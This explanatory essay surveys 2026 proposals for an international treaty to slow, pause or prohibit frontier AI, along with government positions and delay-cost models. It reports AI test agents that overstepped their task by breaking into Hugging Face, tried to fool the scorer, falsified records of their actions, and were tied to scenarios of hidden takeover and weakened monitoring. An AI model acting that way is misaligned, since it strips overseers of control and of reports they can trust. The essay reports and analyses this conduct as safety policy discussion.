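# An international treaty to slow AI development: the case for it, and the objection that it would concentrate power

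## What is being proposed, by whom, and where do governments stand?

An international treaty to slow AI development would commit states to binding limits on how fast, or how far, anyone on their territory may advance the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force. Researchers, campaigners and legislators are pressing for one because they fear that developers racing one another will build systems that nobody can control. Some heads of AI companies share this fear. The governments of the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have so far refused to slow development through regulation, as Nautilus noted in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

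Opponents, and some supporters, object that a body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would hold great power, and that the people running it could keep that power long after the danger had passed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a version of this objection to a proposed US law. He said its author had written pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also argued that rules for the largest laboratories would let them keep out later rivals.

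### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. The term can be ambiguous in news reports because the Trump administration also prefers "super intelligence", or SI, as a name for AI in general.

Developers train and run AI systems with computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute a developer may use to train one system. Such a cap becomes less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, which lets developers use better methods to reach the same capability with less compute.

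Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them.

The proposals differ in how strongly they would restrain AI development. A slowdown makes development slower, a pause halts it for a time, and a prohibition bans it until stated conditions are met. All of the proposals call for verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Some also call for an approval to proceed, which is a decision under the treaty that a further step of AI development is safe enough to take.

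Concentration of power means that a few people, companies or states gain control over others that is hard to contest. Entrenchment means that an arrangement lets its current decision-makers keep their position after the reasons for it have gone. Requiring approval to proceed could clearly lead to both, because whoever can withhold approval decides who builds and when, and may find reasons to keep withholding it.

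### Treaties, pledges and domestic laws

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Ratification is politically difficult; in the United States, it ordinarily requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Companies are not normally parties, so each state must use its own laws to make the developers on its territory comply. No world police force enforces treaties, so a treaty's effect depends on verification and on what the other parties are prepared to do to a state that breaks it.

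A company or government that abandons a voluntary pledge may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law. Courts can enforce a domestic law with penalties, but only within the country's borders, so an American statute could halt a laboratory in California but not one in China. Nearly everything that governments and companies signed on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 was a pledge or a political declaration.

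### From an open letter to three proposals

The demand for a slowdown reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter to AI laboratories. According to Nautilus, they asked the laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The request depended first on companies to act.

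In October 2025 a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, policymakers and faith leaders went further than the earlier call for a six-month pause. Their Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former British minister, took up these terms in early 2026. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* urged the British government to lead the search for an international agreement.

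Events in the summer of 2026 gave the campaign new arguments. In July, during an OpenAI test, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. By September, the UN-backed scientific panel on AI was warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The proposals from that year differ in what they would stop and in the conditions under which the restrictions would end.

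A negotiated slowdown lets development continue under limits. Its most detailed advocates are the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was read in the White House. In a July 2026 essay, which Axios summarised in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, six authors recommended a deal between all major powers, centred on a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. They would delay superintelligence to 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly and openly, disclosing everything except the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. One of the six, Thomas Larsen, wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The six count concentrated power among the harms a slowdown would reduce, and propose spreading AI capability across more companies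 and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another of the six, told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably won't listen.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for slower improvement of AI models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, publicly agreed with him.

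Under a conditional pause, development continues until a specified event occurs, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, and then stops until someone approves its resumption. Support for this design is partial. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. His condition depends on rivals' conduct, regardless of the state of the models. The Business Times reported in *Beyond our control* that Amodei wants the US government to have authority to halt any model too powerful to contain easily, which would be a conditional pause under one country's law.

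Other people want a pause now, without waiting for a trigger. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan to stop training new frontier models for about ten years. They would enforce this by having chip factories switch to chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, described the aim to Nautilus as a "temporary but durable stop".

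Supporters of a prohibition would ban superintelligence until there is good evidence that it is safe. They include the signatories of the 2025 statement, Lord Hunt, and the campaign group ControlAI, whose founder Andrea Miotti argued in September that governments should not wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti 2026). The best-known politician among them is the US senator Bernie Sanders. Zee News (2026) reported that on 12 September he called on President Trump and President Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He dismissed merely pacing development as easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff.

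What a ban covers would depend on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders defines it as an AI mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". A government could argue that its own system, however capable, fell outside this definition because it was obedient. A definition based only on ability would prevent that argument, but it would also ban a superintelligence that people could control. The 2025 terms make lifting the ban depend on scientific consensus and public support, but they name no body to certify the consensus or measure the support. Any body that did so would decide for the whole world whether development could proceed.

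Some campaigners want countries to act under their own laws without waiting for international negotiations. In September Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every country to do so at once. He wants licences required before development and before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Countries would bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Aguirre is in effect relying on market access to influence developers beyond the direct reach of a country's laws.

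### Where governments stand

The governments most willing to sign something are mostly not those that host the leading developers. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement with 22 signatories, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The states would have to meet but would have no duty to stop anything. The statement is not binding, names no thresholds and proposes no slowdown. The Jakarta Post noted in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) that the United States,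 China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the original list of signatories.

By late November, the signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, whom Head Topics quoted in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. France has its own text, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market.

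Macron was addressing a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states at the summit to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and that it is not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres said its purpose was not to stop innovation.

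He did, however, make an argument that runs against the usual objection that a treaty would concentrate power. He said that power once shifted between countries but is now passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). On this view, power is already concentrating, partly because international institutions are weak.

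The United States, by contrast, opposes international control of AI. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any global scheme to govern it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In the same speech he called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. At home his administration relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that he and technology executives signed in September. The Brussels Times described it as focused mainly on self-regulation (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

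Congress may take a different line. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wrote in November that its top priority must be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Business Times judged that sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Any such legislation would be domestic law, and a treaty would still need a president willing to negotiate it.

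Chinese officials speak far more favorably of international rules. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 28 September that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and is willing to keep talking to the United States, as Xinhua reported in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further on 23 October, saying that the two countries should discuss global rules and standards and should keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Глава МИД КНР призвал к совместным усилиям Китая и США* (2026).

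None of these statements endorses a slowdown, and one strand of Chinese policy would be hard to reconcile with a strict treaty. In late November, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should not stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, El Balad reported in *الصين*. He presumably meant American export controls on chips. But a treaty that rationed compute would also need barriers of some kind, and the Chinese government would want to know who controlled them.

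Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments have advanced slowly. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The presidents also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In remarks reported by the Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

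Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with AI, trade and Iran on the agenda. The next day Bessent announced one result on AI, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve it and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that it appears in no written statement from the talks. In Xinhua's account, which Rediff quoted in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

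Even by Bessent's account, the understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit how capable the systems become. He said American laboratories must keep their lead, and that same week the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

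## What would a delay buy, and what would it cost?

People who want a slowdown, pause or prohibition assume that researchers and governments would use the extra months or years to make advanced AI safer. But a delay would also postpone whatever good the technology would do. How long a delay would be worthwhile depends on a few quantities that people estimate very differently.

### The argument from time

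The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on what he calls capability restraint that slowing AI development would give alignment research a chance to catch up. In his account, developers build more capable systems at each stage, and before each stage somebody has to work out how to keep the next systems from causing a catastrophe, which takes time. If capabilities advance faster than researchers learn to align the systems, developers will at some stage build systems that nobody can control.

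The claim about relative speed may be wrong, because alignment may turn out to be easy, or AI systems may do most of the alignment research quickly. Carlsmith has high hopes for such automated research, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But automated researchers would also need time, and someone would first have to make sure they were reliable.

The argument for a delay holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as in some realistic futures AI kills or disempowers everyone unless people get more time. Carlsmith remarks that anyone who accepts that such futures are realistic and still rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die in them.

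How long a delay needs to be depends on what people would do with it. If AI systems can safely do alignment research, a few years might allow a great deal of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, think that people today are not intelligent enough to solve the problem, and they would use the time to produce more intelligent people who could. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work.

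### What the July attack adds

The best-documented evidence from 2026 is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the targets were unintentionally impossible to break into this way.

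METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, produced it with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

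METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to generate the test answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers they had obtained improperly. Early accounts of the motive were milder. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data, and that a Hugging Face employee thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

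The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they joined it anyway. This counts against the common hope that more intelligent systems will go wrong less often because they will better understand what people want.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the attack with cases documented only six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judged the incident "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about six months leading agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research.

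Readers of her essay were less sure. One asked how a takeover would follow, and another wondered why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines without an internet connection. A third suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. If so, the agents are less sinister but not much safer, since people will also give hard tasks to far more capable systems.

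OpenAI's own findings give some support to the claim that safety work is lagging. The company concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had also missed several warnings that its models were breaking out of test environments. But OpenAI had two months to act on the behaviour and did not stop it, so a delay would help only if something made developers use the extra time for safety.

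The attack is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted to harm or rule people. They put little effort into deceiving human investigators. Most were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran under reduced safeguards. One incident also cannot establish a trend in the gap between capability and alignment.

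In its investigation, METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

In late July, just before this investigation began, METR called for broader inquiries that would also look for root causes. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR acknowledges a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry is a small example of the work that Carlsmith's argument is about. If a company trains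 its next model before investigators have finished, it may repeat a fault that nobody understands yet.

### What waiting costs

The greatest harm from a delay is that the benefits of AI would arrive later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He expects that an aligned superintelligence would develop cures and rejuvenation therapies that prevent most of these deaths. If he is right, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths.

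Other dangers to civilisation also continue during a delay. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in that time, and an aligned superintelligence might have helped to prevent it. Some of these dangers may grow. Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe probably rises as existing AI gives more people the relevant skills, and halting the most advanced models would not take those skills away.

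Ending a delay carries its own risk. If a treaty limits training while chips and methods keep improving, developers can use all the accumulated improvements at once when the limits lift. Bostrom warns that this jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between.

AI capabilities could jump sharply when a halt ends. Carlsmith cites an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued through a four-year halt, the same performance would need only 1/64 as much compute at the end as at the beginning. He expects progress to slow during a halt, though, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. He would also prefer restraints to continue at each new level of capability, with developers moving up only after meeting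 the safety standard for the next step, and he thinks it a mistake to picture one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. Who decides whether a developer has met the standard would depend on the treaty's design.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom asks what timing for superintelligence would be best for people alive now, leaving aside anyone born later. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which others have used. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

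His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if it is launched, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at launch, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

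That startling figure comes from an unrealistic choice, since people could also launch later and more safely. Bostrom therefore adds time. In his next model the risk from AI starts at p and shrinks by a constant proportion each year as safety work proceeds, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

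where r is the continuous rate at which AI risk declines, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400.

With an initial AI risk of 20%, the best delay in the model depends on how quickly safety work reduces the remaining risk. If it removes 5% of that risk each year, waiting is not worthwhile. At 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and at 50% it is about two and a half years. At 90%, it falls to about 15 months because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense in the model only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace.

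Bostrom tests the result under other assumptions. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because they place less value on centuries of extra life. So should people who dislike gambling with the life they already have. Old, ill or very poor people have more reason to hurry, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst-off would choose an earlier date.

He also thinks that the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Researchers can study only the predecessors of highly capable systems until those systems exist. After that, they can test the systems themselves and use them to help with safety work, so he expects rapid safety gains for some months, followed by slower ones. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing briefly before using it widely.

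Bostrom's formula of hurrying towards advanced AI capability and then pausing conflicts with the ten-year halt that Wesley Holliday and his co-authors proposed, which would stop developers well before they reached that capability. But the formula doesn't account for whether anyone could stop at the right moment. With several companies close together and none willing to wait, hurrying might leave no time for the pause.

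Bostrom denies that his models imply any particular policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers and notes that he has left out the interests of humanity's whole future. Some critics think that omission invalidates his analysis. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

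In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that counting healthy life-years leaves out other things ordinary people want, such as for the world not to end. Another commenter argued that the choice of moral view had settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse that view all things considered, but wants to know what follows from it because it may be one part of a sound position. He added that governments in practice give little weight to people who do not yet exist. His critic cited climate policy and nuclear waste as evidence that governments do give them some weight.

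Another objection is that Bostrom compares long lives only with death. A commenter described a third outcome, in which powerful people align superintelligence to themselves and permanently dominate everyone else. If that is a serious possibility, AI could go badly even if humanity avoids extinction.

### When another year pays

A simpler calculation shows where Bostrom and Carlsmith part. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and let d be the amount by which one more year of safety work would reduce it. Let h be the chance that something else kills a person, or destroys civilisation, during that year. Going ahead now succeeds with probability 1 − p. Waiting succeeds with probability (1 − h) × (1 − p + d), because people have to survive the year and then survive the launch. For small values of h, waiting is better when

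d > h × (1 − p)

Another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by more than the yearly background risk multiplied by the chance that AI goes well. The background risk is multiplied by that chance because someone who dies while waiting misses the benefits of AI only if there would have been benefits. Bostrom credits an equivalent rule to Damon Binder. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

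Carlsmith considers Bostrom's background death rate of 2.5% a year too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day also comes to a little under 0.8% a year. He gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die later. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, but it would become too low over several decades as the people now alive grew old.

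Carlsmith's larger disagreement is moral. He thinks future generations should count heavily, so the end of civilisation matters far more than the deaths of individuals. He puts the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 10% a century, or roughly 0.1% a year.

The table applies the rule to an AI risk of 20%, which leaves an 80% chance that AI goes well. The last column shows the results if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year.

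| Background risk | Yearly rate | Fall in AI risk needed to justify one more year | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of people now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 2 percentage points | none |
| Death of people now alive (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 0.6 points | about 10 years |
| End of civilisation (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 0.08 points | about 29 years |

In the first year, safety work lowers the AI risk by 2 percentage points, from 20% to 18%. At Bostrom's rate, this is just short of enough to justify waiting. His full formula gives a delay of eight months instead of none, mainly because it also counts the years that people live while they wait. At Carlsmith's rate for individuals, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has fallen to about 7%, and for civilisation as a whole, until it has fallen to about 1%.

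People who agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast safety work is progressing can still differ by decades over how long a delay should be. Much of the disagreement between those who want a pause of months and those who want one of many years is about whose interests to count.

The rest concerns the pace of safety work, and the last column assumes a fast one. Researchers are unlikely to remove a tenth of the remaining risk every year for 29 years, since they will probably solve the easier problems first. Carlsmith thinks it would be quite easy to cut the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He concludes that a well-coordinated world would wait at least several years. If researchers cut the risk by only 0.3 points a year, starting from 20%, delay would on balance harm people now alive at either death rate but still benefit civilisation.

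A delay would need to reduce AI risk by more if it made the world more dangerous in other ways. If the yearly risk to civilisation rose from 0.1% to 1%, perhaps because of engineered diseases, another year of delay would need to cut AI risk by 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.08 to be worthwhile. Any extra danger from a sudden jump in AI progress when the delay ended would also have to be subtracted from the benefit. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would keep limits in place until someone formally proved that AI was safe, because beyond some point the remaining AI risk would fall too slowly to justify waiting longer.

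### Is the danger too speculative to act on?

Some people reject the whole calculation because nobody has built a superintelligence. They can argue that the 20% figure is a guess, while the deaths that better medicine might prevent are happening now. On this view, governments should deal with harms they can observe and wait for evidence before acting on others.

Carlsmith's essay takes the danger seriously from the start and does not try to refute this view. He asks those who hold it what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds, and what would change them. The July attack is part of an answer to the second question, because before it, an account of a thousand agents secretly organising against their developer's instructions would have sounded like speculation. A superintelligence that people cannot stop is still a forecast.

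A low estimate of the danger weakens the case for delay. If AI risk is only 1%, another year of delay must remove about three quarters of it to be worthwhile at a death rate of 0.75%. At the 0.1% rate for civilisation, removing a tenth would be enough. Carlsmith thinks some campaigners call for restraint at risks of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk is falling.

The benefits of superintelligence are speculative too, so someone who dismisses the danger because it is a forecast should be just as wary of the 1,400-year life expectancy. Bostrom's 97% figure depends on medicine that nobody has invented. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, his formula would put the highest acceptable risk at 33%.

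It is also unclear whether waiting for evidence of danger is safe. According to a summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher expects the danger to become plain if progress is gradual, because people will be able to see what existing systems can do instead of extrapolating. Cotra is less confident. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and she fears that later ones will hide their activity from people, or that companies will play down what they find. Carlsmith's response to this uncertainty is to create ways of slowing AI development before they are needed, so that governments can use them if the evidence of danger grows stronger.

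## Why an agreement between states, when one company or country could slow down alone?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can pause on its own, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. If a company is six months ahead and spends those months on safety work, its nearest rival will have caught up by the end, and the company must then resume or fall behind. The pause can therefore last only as long as the lead, and racing tends to keep leads short, even when the racers intend to use them for safety work.

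A company can also drop out of the race for good. It could then put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results, but the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before.

Carlsmith sees advantages in acting alone. A cautious developer can slow down without negotiating and without a central authority to enforce limits on others, so there is less risk of concentrating power. A government can also make all the companies in its country slow down together. Carlsmith is more optimistic about such a law than about international limits, though still fairly pessimistic overall. If developers abroad kept going, that government would face the same problem as a company that slowed down alone.

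### What companies have promised

According to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy said that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. Anthropic dropped this unilateral promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company argued that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

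The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some of the old unilateral commitments are now recommendations to the industry. One is that developers whose models reach certain capability thresholds should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will work to advance these recommendations, but it does not commit to following them if other developers don't. It still commits to minimum protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what competitors do.

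People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued over whether the older kind of commitment had ever required a company to pause while others continued. One conceded that the wording he quoted did not mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay as applying only if everyone else delayed too. On either reading, Anthropic could rewrite its own promise, and it gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason for doing so.

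### Amodei's three steps

Seven months later Amodei, Anthropic's head, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. He asked every frontier company to act as though the attack had happened to it.

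Amodei saw little sense in the pause researchers proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

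Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators, such as METR, who would have the same kind of access as employees and would check whether each company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree to common safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

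A company can take only the first of these steps alone, and having evaluators on site does not slow development. Evaluators are mainly useful for letting outsiders confirm a slowdown that several companies have agreed to. OpenAI made the same commitment soon afterwards. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

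Amodei also believes that one company's example can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he wrote, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a competition over safety.

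The November essay called for legislation including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Thezvi asks how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong, and whether Amodei would favour a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove his worry about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons.

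Amodei's conditions for slowing down make the last step harder. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter limits on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto.

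### Could the United States slow down alone?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the usual objection to slowing down alone, which is that Chinese laboratories would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The article compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, because they train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work. They also learn from espionage, blog posts and gossip.

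If the leader slows down, its followers have less to copy. Suppose copying puts Chinese laboratories six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. The Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. The effect of limiting American companies' compute is less certain, but it would probably use up only part of their lead. China is short of chips, and each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of it slows progress less than one might expect.

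If this is right, the United States has more room to act alone than its lead suggests. A seven-month lead would last 14 months if the follower, with no one to copy, could manage only half its former speed. That would reach the lower end of Amodei's year or two, but fall far short of the ten-year halt that Holliday and his co-authors want and of the AI Futures Project's target of 2040.

Holding back releases would also do little about the danger inside the companies because, as the author acknowledges, it does not slow the growth of capabilities. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model, so a later release date would not have stopped them.

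### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether two countries could keep an agreement depends partly on what each would want to do if it expected the other to hold back. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

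A stag hunt gives more reason for hope. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if he expects the other to, and to hunt a hare if he doesn't. Either outcome is stable once both hunters expect it, and both prefer the stag.

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt. In his example, your country believes that if it builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction. Otherwise, the resulting world order favours your country. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and any survivors live under the rival's order. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10% and the resulting order is somewhere between the two.

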